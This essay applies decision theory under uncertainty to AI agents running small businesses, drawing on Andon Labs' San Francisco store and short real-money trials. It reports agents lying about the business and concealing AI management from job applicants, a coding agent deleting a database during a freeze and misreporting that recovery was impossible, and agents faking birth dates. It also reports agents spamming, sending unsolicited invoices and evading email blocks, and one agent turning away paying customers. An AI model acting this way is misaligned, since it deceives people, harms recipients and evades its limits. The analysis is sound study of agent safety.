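Staying open for a week and then deciding is an adaptive plan, which specifies in advance what new information would change the firm's course and what the firm would do instead. Lempert and colleagues describe a scheme by James Dewar, also at RAND, that combines actions to influence the future, hedges against bad outcomes, and signposts, which are observations that show when the plan needs to change.

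In their own main example, a long-term environmental policy, fixed goals did badly. One plan required pollution to stop growing even while the economy grew, and it failed when cutting pollution turned out to be very expensive. They then added a trigger that relaxed the goal if its cost exceeded 1 percent of national income, but the revised plan still did much worse than the best alternative in 51 of 2,278 scenarios. In the worst of these, pollution kept growing and led to waves of epidemics.

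For a small firm, the timing of the trigger can matter as much as its level. If the shop waited a month before deciding whether to close, it would survive only 76 scenarios, fewer than if it had closed on the first day, because the extra three weeks of wages would use up cash it needed later. Yet one week of sales is weak evidence, especially for a shop with few customers, and an agent that reacts to every quiet week will pay the $4,000 reopening cost unnecessarily. It could look for earlier or clearer signs than its own sales, such as cancelled bookings or an official closure order.

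A workable trigger needs a number, a date for checking it and an action the firm can still afford by then. "Cut costs if things get worse" has none of these. An agent should keep the trigger outside its conversation, for example in a scheduled program that compares the bank balance with a threshold every morning. A trigger kept only in the agent's notes could fail the way the demand for proof of the board meeting did in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

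### Info-gap and its starting point

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed a different test of robustness, called info-gap decision theory, for people who have an estimate but don't know how wrong it might be. The agent first sets the lowest result it will accept, *r*. For each action it then finds the largest error in the estimate that would still leave the result at *r* or above:

robustness of *x* = the largest *h* for which profit(*x*, *p*) ≥ *r* for every *p* within *h* of the estimate.

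Under this method, the agent picks the action that still meets the owner's profit requirement under the largest error in its estimate. Suppose the agent estimates that supplier A has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the owner needs an expected profit of at least $310. Buying everything from A meets that target if the true chance is no more than 9 percent, so it tolerates an error of 4 percentage points. Buying half from A tolerates an error of 3 points, and buying everything from B never earns $310. If the owner would accept $290, the ranking reverses. Buying everything from A then tolerates an error of 6 points, buying half tolerates 7, and buying everything from B meets the target however unreliable A is. An owner who insists on a higher profit is therefore also choosing to rely more on the estimate.

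The main objection, which the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has pressed for years, is that the calculation starts from an estimate that may be little more than a guess under deep uncertainty. It searches outwards from 5 percent and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't compare the plans further away. If the 5 percent came from several quiet years and border closures have raised the true figure to 40, a tolerance of 4 points gives no assurance that a plan will work. Sniedovich also argues that the method is only a version of maxmin applied to a small region around the estimate.

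Ben-Haim's defenders reply that people usually have some estimate, and that it helps to see how much performance they must give up to tolerate a larger error in it. That seems right for estimates about a supplier with a long record. But owners' guesses about the length of the pandemic ranged from weeks to most of a year, so they had no sensible estimate to start from, and a wide list of scenarios was the better tool.

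### What an agent can add, and what it will miss

An agent can run scenarios far more easily than a human manager. Lempert and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people playing out a plan in their heads usually handle no more than three variables and six steps. An agent can write a short program that works through the shop's 120 scenarios in under a second, and run it again whenever the landlord or a supplier changes the terms. Adding ten possible dates for the arrival of government aid would raise the number of scenarios to 1,200, but the program would take hardly any longer to run.

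But every run relies on the same assumptions, including that wages stop on the day the shop closes. If the law requires a month's notice, closing costs another $6,000 and the shop can last only five months instead of eight. That would be an ordinary error, and all 1,200 scenarios would repeat it.

A scenario missing from the list is a harder problem. All 120 scenarios describe a single interruption with sales at one constant level. If the shop had to close twice, it would pay the reopening cost twice, and it could survive only six months of closure in total. Lempert and colleagues consider too narrow a set of scenarios the greatest weakness of their method, and advise analysts to include doubtful ones at first and remove them later. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by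 electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day, but nobody at the time could have known which to believe.

A language model can probably suggest more kinds of shock than a busy owner, but it draws on text about things that have already happened or that somebody has imagined. An agent can get around this by starting from the damage instead of the cause. In 2019, it could have asked how its shop would cope with three months without customers. It would not have needed to think of a virus, since thinking about roadworks outside the door would have led to the same question. It would have learned how much cash the shop needed and what closing would cost.

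The agent would probably not have foreseen the government's response, which helped many firms survive. Failing to plan for a good scenario can cost a firm as much as failing to plan for a bad one. An owner who expected no help and closed permanently in March 2020 to save the remaining cash could not have used the loans that came soon afterwards. In the survey by Bartik and colleagues, only 1.8 percent of businesses had closed permanently because of the pandemic, while 41.3 percent had closed temporarily.

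## The San Francisco store: leases, hiring and decisions that are hard to undo

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district before its agent, Luna, had chosen anything to sell. The shop, Andon Market, therefore began with less freedom to change course than a firm that closed temporarily in the spring of 2020 and could still reopen.

### The shop from April to September

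The rent was $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the full term, which is 2.7 times the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave the agent. The agent also had a corporate card, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs told the agent to do whatever it wanted with the space. The agent chose the concept, set the prices, found suppliers and commissioned a muralist.

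The shop opened in April 2026 with books, prints, games, branded merchandise and a large number of candles. Within weeks, Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The agent bought very few of some other goods, such as two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies of a book about mushrooms.

The agent interviewed job applicants by video for five to 15 minutes each, did most of the talking, and offered jobs to about half of them, RetailWire reports. It did not tell applicants that their manager would be an AI unless they asked, because it thought telling them would cause confusion and put off good candidates. It then forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with the country menu on a website for odd jobs.

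The agent also made false statements about the business. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes an NBC News report in which the agent said on the phone that the shop sold tea. Minutes later it emailed to say that this was untrue and that it tended to make up plausible details under pressure. Andon Labs stopped using the voice system, but the agent also made a false claim in writing when it told NBC News that it had signed the lease.

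The bank balance fell from $100,000 at the start of the project in March to $61,186 five months later. That figure comes from 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of Perrigo's Time magazine article *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). The balance fell by about $7,800 a month on average, only slightly more than the rent. Two full-time workers in San Francisco would cost at least another $6,000 a month, so either sales covered the wages and the stock, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account. At that pace, the money would run out around April 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

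In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an account by the local news site SFGate, which visited and found no customers and nothing useful to buy. One visit is weak evidence about the store's sales, but it fits the falling balance.

### A dismissal that came late

The worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts lost the job in July 2026, and Andon Labs made the case public in August. The agent had written a staff handbook six days before the worker was hired, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report in The Decoder. Under its rules, three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones would lead to dismissal. At the worker's rate of lateness, the third late arrival would have come after about four shifts.

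But the handbook had dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, and the shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the worker was alone. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Other employees described the agent to Time as an easygoing manager who had told them not to worry too much about being late.

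Andon Labs eventually asked the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent found the handbook and at first suggested something milder than dismissal, which TechFeed describes as a verbal caution and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as a formal warning. A member of the lab's team then told the agent that people had already held several formal conversations with the worker, without success. The agent went through the full history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

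Accounts disagree about what happened before that. Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training from the agent. However, TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs review that counted 27 unexcused late arrivals under the San Francisco and Stockholm agents and no warnings for any of them. This may be partly because the lab's own staff gave some of the warnings. The reports also name different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

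People started the review, supplied the fact that changed the agent's recommendation, and could have refused to act on it. Andon Labs therefore overstates the agent's role when it calls this the first known case of a language model, acting as a manager, making the final decision to dismiss someone. Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

### Which decisions could the shop take back?

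Whether a decision can be undone is usually a matter of degree. It also depends on who is affected, because a firm may recover easily from a decision that puts someone out of work.

| Decision | Who made it | How far anyone could undo it | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year lease | People at Andon Labs | Very little, unless a new tenant takes over or the landlord agrees to end it | Andon Labs |
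| Shelf prices | The agent | Fully, within minutes | The shop, briefly |
| Art on consignment | The agent | Almost fully, since unsold work goes back | The artist, while the work sits unsold |
| Surplus candles | The agent | Partly, by selling them at a discount | The shop |
| Mural | The agent | The shop could paint over it but not recover the fee | The shop |
| Hiring | The agent chose, Andon Labs became the employer | Partly, at the price of a dismissal | The worker and Andon Labs |
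| Dismissal | The agent recommended it, people approved it | Partly, by offering the job back | The worker |

People made the largest commitment, the lease, without the agent, and they also made the final decision on the dismissal. Most of what the agent decided alone was small and could be at least partly undone, so the shop's record is little evidence of how the agent would handle a large commitment it could make alone.

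Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, gives a similar account. According to the post, the agent made dozens of decisions a day, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consulted "the Board" when it met broken tools or strategic uncertainty. But the agent has falsely claimed to have signed its own lease, so its account of its own independence is not reliable evidence, and the company's logs would be better.

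Small decisions can still add up to a large one, as the newsroom agent's $80 orders could have done. The shop could sell off any single box of candles, but it could not get back the $39,000 that had left its account by August. An agent that checks only whether each purchase is reversible would miss how the purchases add up.

Because Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay, the agent's mistakes did not reduce anyone's wages. The guarantee could not make up for losing the job, so there was good reason for people to review the dismissal. It also did not help the applicants who were not told that an AI would manage them. An applicant who turned down another offer before finding out might not have been able to get it back.

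### What it is worth to wait

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of avoiding irreversible commitments by comparing two planners deciding whether to develop natural land. One treats today's average estimates as certain, and the other knows that better information is coming. The second should be slower to develop, because it can still develop a preserved forest later but can't bring back one it has cut down. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

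Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat a chance to invest as an option, a right that the firm can use now or keep for later. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. A project can therefore be worth postponing even when it is expected to be profitable.

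A shop can often do better than simply wait, because it can pay for a trial. Suppose a store costs 100 to open, in thousands of dollars, and will prove to be worth either 180 or 60. The firm can't recover the 100 once it has spent it. A pop-up stall costs 10 and reveals which kind of store it would be. If *p* is the chance of the good case, opening the store at once has an expected profit of

180*p* + 60(1 − *p*) − 100 = 120*p* − 40.

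If the firm tries the stall first, it opens the store only in the good case, where it gains 80. The expected profit is 80*p* − 10.

| Chance of the good case | Open the store now | Try the stall first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −16 | 6 |
| 40% | 8 | 22 |
| 60% | 32 | 38 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 68 | 62 |

The stall has a higher expected profit than opening at once if *p* is below 0.75, and a higher one than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.125. An agent therefore doesn't need an exact probability. If it can say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the stall has the highest expected profit throughout that range. The stall is also the best choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 40 for opening at once and 80 for doing nothing. Under maxmin applied to the outcomes themselves, doing nothing is still the best choice, because the stall can lose 10.

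In 1983 Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that only the possibility of bad news makes an irreversible investment worth delaying. He called this the bad news principle. In the example, if a good store were worth 280 instead of 180, both plans would gain the extra 100 in the good case, and the threshold would stay at 0.75. If a bad store were worth 40 instead of 60, the threshold would rise to 0.83. If a bad store were worth 100 or more, the firm would never regret opening it, so the stall would be a waste of money.

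This principle gives an agent a quick check before it spends money on delaying a decision. The agent should ask what it could learn by waiting that would change its mind, and how much it would lose if it had already gone ahead. An agent that keeps postponing because a product might be a huge success is paying for information that would not change its decision.

It also shows why terms that limit a loss are valuable. Suppose Andon Labs could have paid an extra $500 a month in the first year, or $6,000 in total, for the right to leave at the end of that year. Leaving could have saved two years' rent, or $180,000. If the premises would otherwise have been useless to the company, the right would have been worth buying as long as the chance of using it was above about 3 percent. If the company could have sublet the premises at half the rent, the threshold would have been about 7 percent.

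The agent's consignment deals worked the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose the shop can buy a print that sells for $40 for $20, or take it on consignment and pay the artist $28 only if it sells. If *s* is the chance of selling it, buying earns 40*s* − 20 on average and consignment earns 12*s*. Consignment is better unless *s* is above about 0.71, and a new shop that doesn't know its customers can rarely be that confident about a print. Candle suppliers may not offer such terms, but the agent could have started with one small box of each kind and reordered whatever sold.

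None of this proves the lease was a mistake. Andon Labs wanted to learn how an agent runs a shop and manages people, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Petersson hoped the store would make the public think about AI managers. A weekend stall would have served that purpose badly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing the startup. Either way, the lease could benefit Andon Labs even if the shop loses money. An owner who needs the shop's profits should not copy that decision.

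### When holding back is the costly choice

The example assumes that the stall gives a perfect answer and that the store is still available afterwards. Real trials don't guarantee either. If there were a one in four chance that somebody else would rent the site during the trial, the expected profit from trying the stall first would fall to 60*p* − 10, and the stall would be better only when *p* is below 0.5. Losing the site is as hard to undo as signing a lease, so waiting can also be an irreversible decision.

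A noisy trial is also worth less, because the firm misses some good stores and opens some bad ones. If the stall's result is right only 80 percent of the time, whether the store would be good or bad, acting on it has an expected profit of 72*p* − 18. The stall is then the best choice only when *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.46. An agent whose estimate runs from 0.3 to 0.7 can no longer be sure that the trial is best, so it again needs either a better estimate or a rule for ambiguity.

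Commitment can also win better terms. A landlord may charge less per month for a three-year lease than for a three-month one, and a supplier may offer credit only to a shop that promises regular orders. If committing at once cut the store's cost from 100 to 90, its expected profit would be 120*p* − 30, and the threshold for the stall would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Commitment can also help the shop keep good workers, who will probably look for steadier jobs if they are offered only a series of one-week contracts.

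The agent waited too long to dismiss the employee. Delaying a dismissal has option value only if the agent is collecting information and will act on it. This agent recorded only about a third of the late arrivals and had forgotten the rule it needed to interpret them.

Like the pop-up stall, a prompt warning would have been a small step that the shop could reverse if it proved unfair. The worker's next few shifts would then have shown whether the problem could be fixed. The agent's own handbook set out that sequence. Without an early warning, the worker had less chance to improve, colleagues had to cover for the absences, and the agent didn't learn how the worker would respond. Forgetting the policy may have made the eventual dismissal more likely, even though it looked like leniency for months.

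### Getting agents to recognise what they cannot undo

Researchers first studied this problem with agents in small simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, includes a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The agents earned points only for reaching the goal quickly, and they learned to push the box into the corner.

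Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed a remedy in 2018. Their method reduces the agent's score when an action makes situations harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. If the method instead compared the world with how it looked at the start, the agent would also lose points for changes that other people made, and might try to prevent them. For example, a shop agent would then have a reason to stop an employee from resigning.

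Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related penalty based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It resembles option value in economics, except that the designers don't need to know which option will matter. Both methods require someone to decide how heavy the penalty should be, because even selling a candle is strictly irreversible, and an agent that avoided every irreversible change could not run a shop.

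An agent also has to work out which actions are irreversible. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to look at two moments from an agent's experience and guess which came first. If the network can nearly always tell, as with a glass before and after it breaks, the change between them probably can't be undone. In simple test tasks, agents that used this signal to reject irreversible actions avoided failures and side effects entirely. The problem is much harder for an agent running a new shop, because the shop has signed only one lease and dismissed only one worker, which gives the agent almost no examples to learn from.

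Language models can draw on general knowledge instead. Their training text includes the fact that a lease is binding, but they don't always use such knowledge when they act. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ToolEmu, in which one language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a computer's file system while another acts as the agent. Across 144 test cases with underspecified instructions, even the safest agent took a risky action 23.9 percent of the time. The leading models have changed a great deal since then, but simulated tools remain useful here because testing agents on real accounts could lose real money.

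Agents can also mistake a reversible loss for a final one. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An agent running a shop could make the same mistake by writing off a deposit it was entitled to get back, or by accepting a bad order that the supplier would have cancelled.

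Shishir Patil and colleagues at Berkeley suggested in 2024 that the software around the agent should handle much of this. Their system, GoEX, stores a way to reverse each action if there is one, and otherwise limits the possible damage. In a shop, the software could hold each outgoing order for an hour and cancel it if the agent or a person noticed a duplicate. It could treat a supplier's order as reversible only until the van leaves. The agent wouldn't need to remember any of this, which is useful for one that forgot its own handbook. But software can't undo a dismissal once the worker has read it, so an owner would probably want to approve decisions like that first.

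More recently, Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each, TechFeed reports. Four of the models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose it in only 20 percent of runs. Three runs are too few to say much about any one model, since a model that recommends dismissal half the time would have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three. The replays also began after people had assembled the case, so they didn't test whether a model would have noticed the lateness.

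The models showed a more consistent weakness in the search for a replacement. The leading applicant's record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, but the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays, and some read the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous worker, they asked for references first in 18 of the 21. The agent running the shop then failed to reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of 21 replays.

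The trial shift was a reasonable idea, because it takes little time and is easy to reverse. But one supervised day reveals little about whether someone will keep arriving on time for months, and the shop had just had trouble with lateness. References would have addressed that more directly, but the agent dropped the requirement once it became inconvenient. Andon Labs then made at least one successful reference check a condition of the job. Nobody could complete one, and the shop did not hire the applicant.

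## Trials of a few days with real money: agents that held back and agents that overreached

Andon Market owes rent every month, whatever its agent does. In several short trials in 2026, agents started or took over firms with no premises or staff, so inaction cost them almost nothing. Some agents held back so much that they sold nothing, while others billed strangers for work nobody had ordered.

### Fifteen firms in 77 hours

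In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three models came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ran five firms each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every firm started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also start more agents to help them. The firms opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

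The rules banned cold outreach, or contacting people who haven't asked to hear from the firm. Firms had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The agents had to manage without human help.

| Model | Firm | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
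| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |

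Astra lost the least on average, at $89, followed by Fable at $203 and Neon at $256. Fable took in $697.91, nearly all of it from funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). Neon's only sale brought in $128.

Assuming each loss is spending minus revenue, Fable's firms spent about $1,711 and earned back 41 cents per dollar, Neon's spent about $1,410 and earned back 9 cents per dollar, and Astra's spent $447 and earned back nothing.

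### What the agents refused to do

Astra spent an average of only $65 per firm on advertising. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a firm's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help, about four per firm, although the trial's rules excluded such help. It also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours.

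Turning that customer away was an ordinary error, because the agent could have checked the date against the rule. The terms of service are a harder case, because accepting them binds the owner, and an agent may reasonably doubt that it has the authority to do that. But a firm that accepts no terms can hardly use an online service, and an owner who hands over a bank card and a web host presumably expects the agent to sign up for things. The owner could have settled the matter before the trial with one sentence permitting the agent to accept terms, within a limit on the length and cost of any contract.

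Neon worked more independently than the other models and completed tasks that they passed to a human. But it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, which it called "a false statement about identity."

Deep uncertainty does not explain the false birth dates, because an agent knows it has no birth date. A form that requires one is meant for a person. The agent can look for a service that accepts companies, ask the owner to sign up, or do without. Each option may lose the business a sale, but an account opened with false details may be closed without warning, perhaps while it holds customers' money. In a trial that ends after 77 hours, the agent may never face that consequence.

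### Two trials with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs experiments with autonomous agents, had already given agents more freedom. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the company's 24-hour trial in July 2026. The agent took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale, and had $350, an email account and full control of a computer. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

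It began well, taking stock of cash, users and subscriptions, improving the code, and deciding that its time was better spent finding customers. But bot detectors kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers on a user-testing site and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It also sent many emails to people who had signed up to try early versions.

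In the last 12 hours the agent changed the price six times, starting at $4.99 a year and ending at free. It also lost three hours when the web browser used up the computer's memory and the machine restarted, and nothing in its records suggests it noticed the cause. Over the whole day the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. The agent's accounts fell by only $99.50, and the rest was probably the model's computing bill. The company did not let the agent continue beyond the 24 hours.

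In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported a later, larger trial. Seven agents, each with a different model, had 72 hours, $300 and a computer of their own. The prompt this time was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects. It wrote free reports and emailed them to the projects' owners until its email provider stopped it. It then paid for another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. Next it noticed that the payment company Stripe emails a customer whenever a firm issues an invoice. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action."

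Grok 4.5 sold rewritten résumés. It collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News, and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. It also discovered the invoice trick and billed people for another $81.

Most of the other agents did very little. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and the one running on the model Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting can be useful when news is on its way, as with the pottery shop and the ministry's review, but an agent with no customers, no advertisements running and no replies due has no news to wait for.

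Together, the seven agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts and about $2,800 on computing.

People stopped the Qwen agent only after recipients complained about the spam. By then it had sent all 50 invoices, which the company voided. The company stopped the Grok agent when it learned of that agent's invoices. Email limits had blocked both agents before anyone stepped in, but each treated the limit as a delivery problem and found another way to reach the same inboxes.

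### Instructions, rules and access

The trials don't show that the newer models in MMM-Bench behave better than the ones that sent the invoices, because the trials differed in so many other ways.

| | MMM-Bench | Bottleneck Labs, July | Bottleneck Labs, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Start a firm and make a profit | Grow an existing app | Make as much money as possible |
| Money | $1,000 per firm | $350 | $300 per agent |
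| Time | 77 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Contacting strangers | Banned | No limit in the prompt | No limit in the prompt |
| Advertising | Google Ads brought in all 12 sales | Apple and Meta accounts failed | 76 paid views in total |
| Revenue | $825.91 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that must make a profit has a reason to watch its spending. The instruction "Grow this business" is vague about what should grow, so an agent can technically follow it by buying users. Adding "now" to a prompt also makes slow, honest methods such as building a reputation look useless.

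Access probably mattered as much as the wording. The July agent had an inbox but no working advertisements, so email was its main remaining channel. Andon Labs banned that channel and supplied working advertisements, which can reach people who are already searching for the product. These changes would have reduced spam whichever model was in charge.

No model was in both companies' trials, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting. Comparisons within one trial are safer. The seven agents in September had the same prompt and equipment, yet one slept for most of the trial while another billed strangers for thousands of dollars, so the model clearly made some difference. But each ran only once, and a second run might have gone differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had spammed people in July, started the September trial by sending just 20 messages, got no replies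 and turned to buying exposure instead.

### Bewley's rule

The rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 makes holding back the normal response to unknown odds. It uses the same set *C* of plausible distributions as maxmin expected utility. The agent leaves its status quo *a*₀ for another action *a* only if

Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) > Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*₀, *s*) for every *p* in *C*.

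Bewley dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair of actions. If action *a* is better than the agent's current course under some plausible distributions and worse under others, the agent does not rank the two. It switches to *a* only if *a* does better under every plausible distribution.

Fable's figures show how much inaction this can produce. Its 11 sales brought in about $63 each, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on an ad bought something. Each click was worth about $1.08 in revenue, so any firm that paid more than that per click would lose money. Faisal puts the typical rate for firms run by people at about 4 percent, which would make a click worth $2.54.

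Suppose an agent regards any rate between 1.7 and 4 percent as plausible. If clicks cost less than $1.08, advertising pays at every plausible rate, and Bewley's rule lets the agent start. If they cost more than $2.54, advertising never pays. Between those prices, the agent keeps doing whatever it was doing before. At $2 a click, a firm that already advertises will continue and one that never has won't start, even though both hold the same beliefs. An agent following maxmin expected utility wouldn't advertise in either case, because the worst plausible result is a loss of 92 cents per click.

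This dependence on the starting point can be defended when the firm is already running. The owner chose its present course, perhaps for reasons the agent doesn't know, and an agent that reverses course whenever its estimates change slightly is expensive and hard to supervise. The defence fails for a new firm, because nobody chose its status quo and the trial just happened to begin with an empty bank account and a website.

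Nothing in the accounts of MMM-Bench suggests that Astra calculated anything like this, but its behavior resembles what the rule produces, since it left its starting position only for small sums.

### What a small experiment is worth

An agent that doesn't know whether advertising will earn back its cost can test it by buying a few clicks. The pop-up stall gave a clear result about a store that would operate for years, so there was time to use it. An agent whose business will run for only three days has to consider whether any time will remain to use what it learns.

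Suppose clicks cost $2, the true conversion rate is either 1.7 or 4 percent, and the agent considers both equally likely. Each click loses 92 cents in the bad case and earns 54 cents in the good one, so the expected loss is 19 cents a click, and a firm that had to decide once, without a test, would not advertise. As a test, the agent buys 100 clicks a day for two days and continues only if it makes at least six sales. The test loses $38 on average.

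With 200 clicks, the agent should expect three or four sales in the bad case and eight in the good one. Because of luck, the firm would make at least six sales 81 percent of the time in the good case and 13 percent in the bad one. After allowing for the chance of mistaking either case for the other, each further day of trading adds an average of about $16.

| Life of the firm | Expected profit from testing first |
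|---|---|
| 3 days | −$22 |
| 5 days | +$10 |
| 10 days | +$90 |
| 30 days | +$410 |

The test, the prices and the odds are the same in every row. The test starts to pay for itself if the firm operates for about four and a half days, somewhat longer than the 77 hours Andon Labs allowed.

A firm with 30 days left should run the test if the chance of the higher rate is above about 28 percent, while a firm with three days left should run it only if the chance is above about 56 percent. An agent following Bewley's rule would therefore test in the longer-lived firm if every distribution it considered plausible put that chance above 28 percent. But if its plausible distributions included one in which the rate was certain to be 1.7 percent, it would never test, because a test can only lose money under that distribution, and so it would never learn if the rate was actually higher.

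An agent can also spend money on a test that is too small to reduce its uncertainty much. At $2 a click, the $65 that Astra spent on a typical firm would buy about 32 clicks. Even a firm that turned 4 percent of clicks into sales would have a 27 percent chance of selling nothing.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *I spent $220 on Google app ads* (Abe, 2026) describes a two-week campaign for a small puzzle app. Google billed it for 56 installs, but 33 of those showed the pattern of a bot farm and seven came from countries outside the campaign. Only 13 were people. The campaign cost about $4 per billed install but about $17 per real player. An agent that judged it by installs might have increased the budget. Purchases are more expensive to fake, so an agent should judge a test by sales where it can, even though sales come in more slowly.

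Fable's five firms in effect tested five different products. Rescheck Desk looks the most promising, because it spent about $450 and took in $316 from four sales, two short of breaking even. With so few sales, chance could account for the gap, and another two weeks would have shown whether the firm was viable. The funeral firm spent about $841 and made two sales. An owner who could continue would probably close the funeral firm and keep Rescheck Desk going, but the scoring gave Fable no credit for learning this.

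### Was Astra right to do so little?

Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." The other agents' results support that calculation. No firm made a profit, and models that spent more on average ended with larger losses, except that Fable's sales kept its losses below Neon's. Fable's total spending came to about $2.64 per click, more than a click would have been worth even at the 4 percent rate. Leaving an owner's money in the bank is sound restraint when no available plan is likely to earn back its cost in the time allowed.

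But an agent can reach the right answer for poor reasons. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, attributes the conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra's treatment of customers also suggests pessimism. Restraint explains why an agent would not pay to attract people who might never buy, but not why it would turn away someone who has arrived with money after the firm has paid for the advertisement.

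The scoring also favoured idleness. MMM-Bench ranked the models by profit after 77 hours and gave no value to a customer list, a tested product or a working website. A program that did nothing would have lost $0 and beaten all three models. Real firms can rarely sit idle without losing money. Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day, so 77 idle hours would cost it about $800, and an agent that never opened the shop would come last. Year-long simulated tests also change the incentive, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' own test.

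Astra therefore seems right to have spent little on advertising in this contest, though its refusal to serve willing customers seems wrong in any contest. An owner can't learn from either decision how the model would run a firm meant to last. Andon Labs could find out by running the same firms for three months, or by charging each one a daily rent. It could also keep the short trial and add an idle firm to the table, to show that the winner did worse than a firm that did nothing.

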